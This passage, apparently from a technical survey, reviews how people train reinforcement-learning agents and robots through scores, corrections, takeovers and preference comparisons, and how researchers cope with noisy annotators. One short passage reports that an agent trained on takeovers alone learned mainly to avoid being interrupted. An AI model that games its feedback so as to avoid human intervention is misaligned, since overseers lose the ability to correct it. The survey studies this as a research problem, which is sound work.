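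In Hide-and-Seek, people with faster reactions also trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these people's scores lined up more accurately with the agent's actions. If so, GUIDE's fixed one-second shift may be part of the cause, since it fits some people's delays better than others'. Measuring each person's delay before training might reduce this difference.

The findings about individual tests are less certain. Six tests and three games give 18 correlations, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The test scores may also reflect something else, such as experience with video games.

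People who aren't experts in robotics can still have relevant skills. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), people whose jobs involved teaching or training others tended to be better at training an agent, while owning a pet made no significant difference.

### After the trainer leaves

GUIDE's imitator is based on the assumption that a trainer's score depends only on the state and the action. The virtual dog experiment suggests that this is wrong, because people's scores also depended on what the dog had done before.

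Zhang and colleagues provide little evidence that the imitator helps. They show that its predictions look reasonable on a few new trajectories, but they report no run in which the person left and the agent continued with the game's reward alone. The imitator's contribution to the second ten minutes is therefore unknown.

Ji and Chen looked for inconsistent scores in the same 50 people's data. They found moments at least 100 time steps apart that looked almost identical but had received very different scores. They attribute this to trainers raising their standards as the agent improves, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

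Different scores for similar behaviour aren't always mistakes. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards from the environment. The researchers suggest that the ratings captured preferences that the environment's reward left out.

### Turning scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, keeps GUIDE's live phase but replaces the imitator. It assumes that a trainer's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. Within each window of ten consecutive scores, it compares all 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

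Suppose that in the first minute a trainer scores wandering 0.5 and standing still −0.2. By the ninth minute, the trainer expects more and scores heading for the treasure 0.3 and wandering −0.4. A network trained on the first score for wandering and the last score for heading for the treasure would rank wandering higher. Comparing scores within each window gives the right order, with heading for the treasure above wandering and wandering above standing still.

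This works because wandering appears in both windows. If two windows have no behaviour in common, the network has to infer how they relate without a shared reference. Short windows also make timing more important. A one-second error in the delay correction shifts a score by about two decisions, which could reverse a comparison between neighbouring moments.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, fits a separate reward model to each trainer's comparisons. All 50 models then vote on which of two trajectories is better. The normalised share of votes becomes the label for training a final reward model, so a narrow majority gives a weaker preference label than a near-unanimous one.

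Ji and Chen started from agents saved at the end of GUIDE's live phase, which they say lasted five minutes in Bowling and ten in the maze games. They continued training without further human feedback for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games.

| Method | With the top 15 trainers | With all 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE, one trainer per reward model | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
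| Pref-GUIDE Voting | Best overall | Best overall |

In both maze games, agents trained with Voting outperformed those trained with the dense, hand-written reward. This is a strong result for pooled human judgement, although the hand-written reward was only one programmer's attempt and not the best possible one. Training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons worked better than Voting in Bowling but worse in the maze games.

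Voting performed about equally well for the top 15 trainers and for all 50. Ji and Chen conclude that voting makes the result less dependent on the quality of any one person's feedback. However, they describe all 50 models as voting. If all 50 voted in both tests, the two groups of agents learned from much the same reward, so similar results would be expected. A better test would build one reward model from the top 15 trainers' votes and another from the bottom 15's.

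Pooling also can't correct a mistake that most trainers share, which would remain in the final agent's objective.

### Scores from brain signals

Some researchers are trying to spare people the effort of scoring at all. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used brain activity that occurs when someone notices a mistake. A network estimates the probability p that the observer saw an error, and the agent's reward becomes

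r = r_env + α(0.5 − p),

where α controls the weight of the human signal. As in GUIDE, the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards.

In a simulated task where a robot arm moved an object around obstacles, the average success rate was 22% without the brain signals. It rose to 37% at α = 0.3 but fell to 14% at α = 0.5. At the higher weight, the arm also had the fewest collisions on average, and Kim and colleagues suggest it had become too cautious. The standard deviations were 32 to 45 percentage points, so the best value of α is uncertain.

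The signals came from recordings of twelve people who had watched a robot in an earlier study. They never saw this agent, so the experiment doesn't show that a live observer could train it.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) also uses recorded data, but measures changes in blood flow in the brain. It uses this signal to change the reward, adjust the agent's estimates of how good its actions are, and choose which recorded trajectories the agent should learn from most.

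## Corrections and takeovers during robot training

GUIDE's trainers could score an action but could not show the agent a better one. A correction does this by changing what the agent does next. The person can say how to adjust an action, for example "more to the left", or take the controls and move the robot. Both give the agent experience it might never have gained alone.

### Corrections that work after the person leaves

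Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, trained a network on relative corrections. For a robot choosing which way to walk, the person says whether the direction is already the best one or should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. From these answers, a *feedback model* φ learns to predict the correction for any state s and action a. The system then applies it repeatedly,

a_(k+1) = a_k + φ(s, a_k),

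until the action barely changes or the system reaches a limit on the number of adjustments. Suppose the robot is about to walk straight ahead, the best direction is 45 degrees to the left, and each adjustment is 20 degrees. After two adjustments, the robot is only 5 degrees off.

The person gives all the corrections before the agent starts learning the task. For a fixed number of episodes, the model then adjusts the agent's actions in every second episode, and the agent explores alone in the others. The learning algorithm trains on all this experience using the task's own reward. As in HuGE, wrong corrections can waste practice but don't change the objective.

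Schiavi and colleagues tested the method with synthetic teachers on simulated billiards and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the number of training steps by about a third. The robot learned with 350 to 500 corrections and made little progress without guidance. It took about five times as many good-or-bad labels as corrections to get the same effect in billiards, and almost ten times as many with the robot.

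One reason is that most random actions are bad. In billiards, a shot was labelled good if it was within 5 degrees of the right direction, as about 1 in 36 random shots would be. A good-or-bad label on a random shot therefore carries only about 0.18 bits on average, while "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" carries about one bit.

Schiavi and colleagues describe only one test as using real human feedback. They gave 500 corrections for it themselves in under 40 minutes, or about five seconds each. The resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. The test doesn't show how well an untrained person would do.

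The feedback model can also keep running after training to adapt a finished policy to new conditions. Its mistakes then affect the robot's behaviour directly. In a simulated building unlike the training environment, letting the model change the robot's direction freely lowered the success rate from 68% to 61% and raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%.

### Taking the controls

In a takeover, the person controls the robot for some steps and then hands control back. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the common starting point for recent work on takeovers.

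Before training, someone operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that gives a reward when the task is complete. The person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Training then works as follows:

1. The policy controls the robot while an operator watches.
2. If the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held controller for movement in three dimensions.
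3. The system stores the operator's steps in two collections, one for human actions and one for everything the robot does. The policy's own steps go only into the collection of everything the robot does.
4. Each training batch takes half its examples from each collection.

This gives human actions a large weight. If humans take over for 5% of the robot's steps, their actions make up 52.5% of each batch, because they fill all of one half and 5% of the other.

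The learning algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose. It trains a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), to satisfy

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it does not have to copy the operator. If the operator's route works but is slow, the discount γ encourages the policy to find a faster one.

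Luo and colleagues report a 100% success rate on every task, including inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf. Nearly all the policies needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, although most had learned from a similar number of takeovers.

To measure what the takeovers contributed, the researchers removed them and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead. The success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for fitting a panel to a car dashboard. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a movement too quick for an operator to correct usefully. Live corrections seem to matter most when the robot must keep reacting to small errors.

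Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because the critic then overestimates future reward and training can become unstable. They recommend making specific corrections and letting the robot explore on its own between them. The share of steps under human control fell to zero as the policies improved, but someone still had to watch to know when help was no longer needed.

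### How good takeovers are

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people familiar with operating robots remotely. Each supervised a HIL-SERL agent on three simulated tasks. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the participants' takeovers.

People usually took over when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action. Their own actions were often poor. By the reference policy's estimates, reaching the goal took 3.16 times as many steps after an operator's action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. Some of the gap between operators' actions and the best ones may reflect different strategies. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the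 reference policy had learned to grasp it from the right.

The quality of human interventions also varies within a task. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that people picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time but moved inconsistently when the task required precision. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the policy close to the operator's actions where they are consistent and relies more on the critic elsewhere. It reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

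*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to each direction of movement separately, since an operator may be consistent about height but not sideways position. Across four tasks, its method succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a method that used the corrections without this distinction. But people controlled the robot 65% of the time in a cloth-aligning task, so the savings in human effort were uneven.

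### OHP-RL: treating a takeover as a preference

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a series of comparisons. At each step, the system records the operator's action a_p and the action a_w that the policy proposed in the same state, and assumes the operator's action is better.

The policy trains on the task's reward, much as in HIL-SERL, but an extra loss applies in takeover states:

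β(s) (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖).

Here a is the current policy's action, and the double bars denote the distance between two actions. Minimising the loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. Suppose the policy proposed moving 2 cm left and the operator moved 1 cm right. Moving 1 cm right and moving 3 cm right then have the same loss, so the operator has to get the direction right but not the exact distance.

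The *gate* β(s) determines how much the takeovers count in state s. A network learns to output values near 0 in states without takeovers. In takeover states, its target is

σ(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, a)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the critic rates the operator's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the policy's action is equally good, the target falls to 0.5.

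In a takeover state, the gate's target should stay between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the critic's estimates for the operator's action and the policy's action should differ by at most about 1. Because the target stays well above 0, the operator's choice keeps some influence even when the critic rates the policy's action much higher. A mistake that the operator keeps repeating can therefore still pull the policy in the wrong direction.

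A real person used a SpaceMouse to take over control of a real Franka arm in three tasks. The table gives the arm's success rates after training, when it had no human help.

| Task | OHP-RL | SiLRI | HIL-SERL | Imitating takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell from above | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Moving a sand bag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 12% |

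OHP-RL clearly led only on the ball task. Mo and colleagues don't say how many people operated the robot or how skilled they were. They show the amount of intervention only as curves, which fell over time and generally ended lower for OHP-RL. HIL-SERL did far worse on the ball and the sand bag than on Luo and colleagues' own tasks, so its results clearly depend on the task, and perhaps also on the operator and training time.

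Another test with the sand bag gives better evidence that OHP-RL tolerates crude help. The operator only moved the arm away from danger, without trying to advance the task. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while SiLRI's fell from 66% to 30%. This fits OHP-RL's extra loss, which does not require the policy to match the operator's action exactly.

Another test, on the bell task, suggests that the gate helps mainly by distinguishing takeover states from others. With the same gate value in every state, success was 76%. It returned to 100% when the gate learned to make this distinction, even with a constant target of 0.5 in place of the critic's comparison. Using the comparison only made the robot faster, at 2.4 seconds per attempt instead of 3.0.

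### GAINS: inconsistent timing

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of their marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

In GAINS, the timing of a takeover affects the reward. The agent receives 10 points for success and loses 1 point on the step just before a takeover. If the operator's timing varies, the agent will lose a point for the same action only some of the time.

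The GAINS critic estimates the range of possible outcomes for each action, while an ordinary critic learns only the average. To explore cautiously, the agent draws several actions from its policy and takes the one with the best average over its worst estimated outcomes, usually the worst 50% or 70%.

Suppose one action always leads to a total of 6 points. Another leads to 10 points 70% of the time and −1 otherwise. The second action has a higher average, 6.7, but its worst half of outcomes averages only 3.4. The agent therefore takes the first action.

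In the four simulated tasks, a real person decided when to take over, but a trained program then moved the robot. The person could start at most 5 to 15 takeovers per episode, depending on the task. GAINS succeeded at arranging boxes 94% of the time. The success rate was 67 percentage points lower for HIL-SERL and 44 points lower for RLIF, an earlier method that also penalises the step before a takeover.

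GAINS had a clear lead on only two of the four tasks, and Zhang and colleagues had used GAINS to train the programs that took over in those two. The programs' corrections may therefore have suited GAINS better than the other methods. When the researchers removed components of GAINS, the largest drop they quantified, 30.7%, came from undoing a change to the loss function that helps the critic learn from large, rare rewards. Removing the cautious exploration caused a drop of only 13.4%, so some of the lead has little to do with handling inconsistent people.

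In the two real-robot tasks used to test GAINS, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people controlled the robot by moving a second arm of the same design, which the robot copied. GAINS reached success rates above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes, averaged over three runs. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the operators, and they report the amount of human help only for the simulated tasks, as curves.

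Takeovers alone were a poor objective. Without a reward for success, RLIF kept up for the first 3,000 steps and then quickly got worse, as the agent learned mainly to avoid being interrupted.

### Q-OIL: a bonus for going where the operator went

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that takeovers are more useful as hints about where to explore than as examples to copy. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every step of a takeover, which makes the agent more likely to try similar actions.

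A simple bonus can make getting stuck look worthwhile. Suppose the bonus b is 0.1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.97 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. If the agent learned to repeat those steps, the discounted bonuses would add up to about 1.5 at the start of the takeover, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The critic would also pass this value back to the mistakes that had led the operator to step in.

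Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic, Q_task, learns without the bonus. The optimistic critic, Q_opt, learns from

Q_opt(s, a) ≈ r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

on takeover steps, and from the same formula without b on other steps. Each takeover action gains only its own bonus of 0.1, and earlier mistakes gain nothing. The policy maximises the optimistic critic's estimates.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself because takeovers become rarer, leaving no lasting bias. This is only partly convincing, because the old takeovers stay in the stored data and the optimistic critic can keep overrating the operator's actions in those states. The policy's loss also includes a fixed term for imitating takeovers. Unlike HuGE, Q-OIL therefore doesn't separate people's mistakes from the policy, although it limits their influence.

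In a test with four people, two simulated tasks and six methods, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers than the other methods. One operator then supervised training on three tasks with a real robot arm. In these tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

The most informative comparison tested the method with and without its bonus on a two-armed robot that already had a pretrained policy.

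| Task | Success with the bonus | Success without it | Steps under human control, with and without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% and 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% and 23.8% |

The pouring result comes from only ten test attempts per method, but both tasks favour the bonus.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared real operators with synthetic ones. The six methods ranked in the same order with real people as with a synthetic operator that stepped in when progress stalled, but the rankings differed with operators that stepped in at random or after a single bad action. A benchmark can therefore favour the wrong method because its synthetic operator steps in at unrealistic times. Even the best synthetic operator predicted individual takeovers poorly, as only 17.5% of the moments it picked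 in new data were real takeovers.

### More information, but more work

A takeover can carry far more information than a comparison. Suppose an operator controls six kinds of movement ten times a second, and each can go one way, the other way or stay still. Each step then has 729 possible commands, so it carries up to 9.5 bits of information. A five-second takeover could carry up to 475 bits, while the 200 comparisons that guided GEAR's bowl-pushing robot carried at most 200. The real figure for the takeover is much lower, because successive commands are similar and some of the variation is noise. A takeover can also move the robot somewhere it couldn't have reached alone, sometimes all the way to a reward, which a comparison can't do.

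The person has to do much more in return. An operator has to watch live, as GUIDE's trainers do, and also notice a problem in time and steer well enough to fix it. *ROVE (2026)* cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused abrupt jumps and worse behaviour afterwards.

Researchers can make steering easier, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did in their single-arm experiments by removing the controls for rotating the robot's hand. But their eight participants had experience operating robots, and none of the other studies reports testing people without it. The evidence for takeovers therefore comes mostly from operators who were skilled or whose skill the studies don't describe, rather than from non-experts.

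### Replacing the live operator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, cite fatigue, slow reactions and labour costs as reasons to automate takeovers. In their system, AutoSERL, a person demonstrates the task once and marks two recovery points on the path. Three rules then replace the operator:

- If the robot's hand is more than 2 cm from a moving section of the demonstrated path, the system guides it to the nearest point there, unless that would mean going backwards.
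- If the robot gets stuck between the two recovery points, the system returns it to the first one and replays the demonstration up to the second.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening.

Like human takeovers, these movements go into the data from which the policy learns. Liu and colleagues measured how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to succeed in 50 out of 50 test attempts:

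| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hanging up a hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Opening a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The automatic system was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, although it had only one demonstration and HIL-SERL had 20. Its trained policy took 54 steps in the power-plug task, compared with 99 in the demonstration, so it wasn't just copying what it was shown.

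However, everything started in the same position in these comparisons, which suits a system that guides the robot along a fixed path. When Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than a version without interventions, but they did not repeat the comparison with HIL-SERL. AutoSERL removes the need for people to steer the robot during training, but they still had to label successes by hand.

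When the system kept intervening in the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the policy relying too much on outside corrections. They also acknowledge that a single demonstration can't show the robot how to recover from many kinds of failure. *UniIntervene++ (2026)* describes a more flexible approach, in which a second agent learns when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person steps in only for safety.

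## Unreliable labels and the choice of questions in reward modelling

Comparing two clips takes a few seconds and requires no skill with a controller, so untrained people can provide comparisons far more easily than takeovers. HuGE keeps these comparisons out of the agent's objective because they may be wrong. Other researchers fit the objective to people's comparisons, but try to make training robust to unreliable answers or to learn more from each question.

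### Answers that contradict the benchmark

Yang and colleagues measured how often people's answers contradict a benchmark's reward. They used recordings of a simulated robot hand turning a pen to a target position. Some recordings were human demonstrations, and others came from a policy trained by imitation. In an existing set of human comparisons, people's choices contradicted the reward on 60% of the pairs from the demonstrations and 55% of the pairs from the policy.

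Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy, but random mistakes alone poorly explain why more than half of them contradict the reward. Coin flips would contradict it 50% of the time on average, and someone who judges by the same standard as the reward but sometimes makes mistakes would do so less often.

Now suppose people judge by a standard of their own, which conflicts with the benchmark on a share c of the pairs, and also press the wrong key 10% of the time. They contradict the benchmark on

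0.9c + 0.1(1 − c)

of the pairs. This comes to 60% when c is 62.5%. The slips bring the rate closer to half, so the two standards must conflict even more often than the measured rate suggests.

The sample is small, however. If each figure comes from 100 pairs, the dataset size Yang and colleagues give, people who guessed every answer would reach at least 60% about 3% of the time and at least 55% about 18% of the time. The 60% figure is therefore moderate evidence that people used a different standard, while the 55% figure is compatible with guessing.

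Disagreement was lower in other studies. Ibarz and colleagues measured a mistake rate of 5–10% among their Atari annotators. The person who compared the drone's flights chose against their own hand-written reward about 39% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the pen comparisons. Their method, FB-PbRL, learns from the comparisons without fitting a reward model. It first uses recordings without rewards to learn a policy that can pursue many objectives, each described by a list of numbers. It then searches for the list that best matches the clips people preferred, and fine-tunes the policy around it.

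This agent scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two pen datasets by the benchmark's measure, which seems surprisingly good for labels that mostly contradict the benchmark. But on these tasks the training also included a term that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the recordings may explain much of the score. LiRE, which does fit a reward model, scored only 4.5 and 14.4. Yang and colleagues attribute this to LiRE's need for clips that appear in several comparisons, so its low scores aren't clear evidence that the labels made its reward model inaccurate.

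In another test, they corrupted a synthetic teacher's labels for a simulated four-legged robot. FB-PbRL still beat the other methods with 20% of the labels corrupted, but its performance dropped as the share approached 50%. They conclude that poor labels are the main limit on their pen results. However, random corruption can't reproduce a consistent preference. An agent that learned what people really preferred might please them while scoring badly on the benchmark.

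### Clips that score well and look clumsy

A study with five volunteers shows how people can disagree with a reward without making a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked the volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each volunteer read a description of the task and had a short practice round. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference for difficult cases, so the volunteers could see which clip the benchmark scored higher.

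Cao and colleagues give an example of a pair of clips in which the higher-scoring one looks clumsy or indirect. They report that most of the volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in comparisons of this kind. They don't say how many such comparisons there were, so the study shows that volunteers' preferences can disagree with the scores, but not how often.

Their method starts from a rough reward r⁰ and learns only a correction r′ from people's comparisons:

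r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a)).

The rough reward stays fixed, and the correction is always between −1 and 1. In the volunteers' task, the rough reward was the negative distance between the robot's hand and the window handle. This reward guides the hand to the handle but gives no information about opening the window. With 400 human answers, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, a widely used reward-model method that rescores the agent's old experience whenever the reward model changes.

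Cao and colleagues used a synthetic teacher to test the effect of wrong answers on a task in which a simulated arm presses a button. The table shows success rates after training.

| Synthetic teacher | Reward model alone | With a rough reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random by the Bradley–Terry formula | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Flips 10% of its answers | 16.0% | 98.8% |
| Flips 15% of its answers | 2.3% | 46.0% |

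The first row uses PEBBLE and the other two use a different reward-model method with longer training, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Without the rough reward, flipping 10% of the answers nearly ruined learning, whereas similar error rates barely hurt most of the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues. The number of mistakes a reward model can tolerate therefore depends on the task and the method. HuGE still learned when its teacher was wrong about neighbouring rooms a third of the time, but the four-room task is much simpler.

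The rough reward doesn't have to be right. When Cao and colleagues reversed its sign, the button-pressing agent still reached 100%, because the correction learned to cancel it. On a door-unlocking task, however, the agent learned more slowly with a reversed reward than with PEBBLE. Someone still has to write the rough reward, which brings back some of the work that human feedback was supposed to replace. The rough reward also offers little protection against a mistaken standard that all the annotators share, because the correction follows their answers.

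### Learning which annotators to trust

If one person in a group consistently favours the worse clip, that person's answers still contain information, because the opposite answers would be right. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a reward model that can use such answers. It gives each annotator k a trust value w_k and predicts that this person picks clip A over clip B with probability

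σ(w_k (R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the clips' total predicted rewards and σ is the sigmoid function. With a trust value of 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together.

Suppose the reward model scores clip A 2 points above clip B in each of many pairs. If an annotator picks A in a fraction p of them, the trust value that best fits that annotator is ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2.

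| Annotator | Picks A | Trust value | What a vote for B does to the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 1.1 | Narrows it |
| Guessing | 50% | 0 | Nothing |
| Reversed | 10% | −1.1 | Widens it |

The reversed annotator's vote for B therefore counts as evidence for A, whereas an ordinary reward model would count it as a vote for B. With three reliable annotators and one reversed one, each giving the same number of answers, 70% of the votes would go to A. The gap would settle near 0.85 instead of the 2.2 that the reliable annotators alone would produce. The order would still be right, but when there are few answers, chance errors can overturn a smaller gap more easily.

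Hosseini and colleagues rescale the trust values so that the largest absolute value is 1, and they give annotators with values near zero less weight when training the reward network.

### Why the majority decides

The formula does not determine which annotators give reversed labels, because changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. With the signs changed, the agent would maximise the opposite of what the reliable annotators wanted.

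Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with all predicted rewards at zero and all trust values equal. The first updates therefore follow whichever side has more annotators, and the trust values then separate, reinforcing that choice.

They tested this on artificial data with simulated annotators, using 200 runs for each group. The reward pointed the right way in every run with three reliable annotators and one reversed one, and in no run with one reliable annotator and three reversed ones. When the reward network started from large random values instead, only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority ended up right. With smaller random values, about as large as those of a typical new network, every group with a reliable majority still ended up right in at least 92% of runs.

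The method also improved the agents' behaviour. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to sweep a puck into a hole, and one of the four annotators always favoured the worse clip. The agent trained with the method succeeded about 85% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time, and one trained with PEBBLE hardly ever did.

A reversed annotator can be more useful than one who guesses. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with 500 comparisons from two reliable annotators and three who guessed, and the robot earned an average reward of 263 per episode. Replacing one of the guessers with a reversed annotator raised this to 533. This kind of replacement helped in three of the four groups where they could measure its effect.

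Real people disagree in more complicated ways than the simulated annotators, who each followed, reversed or ignored the same reward. A person may be reliable about speed and wrong about balance, but the method gives each person only one trust value. In a test where an annotator reversed only some of their answers, the method mostly ignored that annotator's answers instead of inverting them.

It also needs enough answers from each person to estimate their trust value. In the smallest walking experiment, the five annotators gave an average of about 100 answers each. The volunteers in the HuGE kitchen study gave about 25 each, and the Mechanical Turk workers who trained GEAR in the four rooms gave about seven. Someone who guessed on seven questions would have about a 6% chance of agreeing with the reward model on at least six, and would then look reliable.

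Inverting someone's answers is also risky when they aren't mistaken. Suppose three annotators like a robot to work quickly and a fourth likes it to be gentle, and the gentle clips are usually the slow ones. The system could give the fourth annotator a negative trust value and count their votes for gentleness as votes for speed. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override a legitimate minority view in this way. The method also can't correct a standard that most annotators share, such as the preference for hitting the ball in Pong, because the majority determines which answers count as right.

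### Choosing questions for a crowd

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines reliability estimates with a rule for choosing questions. The agent also receives the environment's own reward, so the method doesn't need a reward model.

The system estimates each trainer's reliability C, the probability that a judgement is correct. When a trainer calls an action right, the system multiplies the odds that it is the best action by C / (1 − C). The experiments used four simulated trainers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which give factors of 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. Approval from the last trainer therefore lowers the odds that an action is best.

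After each episode, the system requests feedback on the actions with the most uncertain estimates. It uses the agent's own experience and the feedback so far to calculate the probability p that an action was the best one available. With four possible actions, the uncertainty is greatest at p = 25%, because the action is then no more likely to be the best than one picked at random. At p = 90%, the uncertainty is 22% of its maximum.

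The most realistic test used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent decided when to give insulin and how much. The table shows how much of the time blood glucose stayed in the target range during training.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Questions chosen at random | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
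| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Feedback added 13 to 24 percentage points, and choosing the questions added another 5 to 8. In simple grid games, the benefit of choosing the questions depended on the layout. It improved a measure of learning speed by 38% over random questions on a map with only a few safe routes, but made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. The researchers suggest that an agent in the taxi game can be uncertain because several actions are equally good, in which case an answer helps little.

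No people took part in these experiments. The agents also stored a separate value for every state and action, which would be impossible for a robot that sees through a camera.

### Comparisons that teach the agent very little

Even with reliable annotators, some comparisons are uninformative because their result is almost certain in advance. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that a poor method for choosing comparisons can waste an enormous number of questions. They study a simplified problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one option from a short list and is scored on the option's reward minus a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy.

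In one example, the options are worth 0, r and r − 2, and the reference policy nearly always picks the one worth 0. At each step, the system draws one option from the agent's current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks a person to compare them.

Suppose r is 10. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best option loses to the worthless one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the second-best loses to it about once in 3,000. The person almost always rejects the worthless option in both cases, so thousands of answers may not show which good option is better. If the system compared the two good options directly, the best would win 88% of the time, and a handful of questions would probably be enough.

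Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 1/64, the agent's score stays at least 0.01 below the best possible for up to

min(κ, e^r / 2)

steps, where 1/κ is the reference policy's chance of picking each good option. The second term grows exponentially with r. It is about 11,000 for r = 10 and about 243 million for r = 20.

The first term limits how widely this result applies. If the reference policy picks each good option 1% of the time, κ is 100 and the bound covers only 100 steps. By then, the system will probably have compared the two good options by chance. The waste is exponential only when the reference policy almost never picks a good option. The guaranteed loss is also only 0.01, so the result shows that the method can fail but doesn't show that it usually does.

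Drawing both options from the agent's current policy can fail too. Many algorithms are optimistic about options whose value is uncertain, so that the agent tries them. Suppose one option is worth 1 and two others are worth 0, and the algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to the best option. If the first question leaves out the best option, the other two still look promising. The agent then keeps comparing those two with each other, which gives no information about how they compare with the best one. Li and Yan prove that the agent's score can stay at least 0.5 below the best possible for exponentially many steps, with a probability of at least 16%.

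Li and Yan's solution is to compare an option from the current policy with one from the previous policy. As the agent improves, so does the policy it is compared with, and the answers stay informative. They prove that the total loss over T steps then grows roughly in proportion to

T^((β + 1) / (β + 2)),

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference policy. When β is close to zero, this is about the square root of T, so the average loss per step is ten times smaller after 10,000 steps than after 100. The bound also no longer grows exponentially with r. But the proof covers only a choice from a fixed list, with no sequence of actions, so it offers no guarantee for a robot that must first find its way to a state before anyone can judge it.

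### Ten times fewer labels for a language model

The largest measured reduction in comparisons from better exploration comes from work on language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to write replies that a judge preferred. Its method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard approach that used 200,000.

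The standard approach collects all its comparisons on replies from the original model, fits a reward model once and then trains the language model to maximise it. The new method works in rounds:

1. The language model writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system considers all 120 possible pairs of replies and sends the judge the pair whose answer it expects to be most informative.
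3. The reward model trains on the 64 answers.
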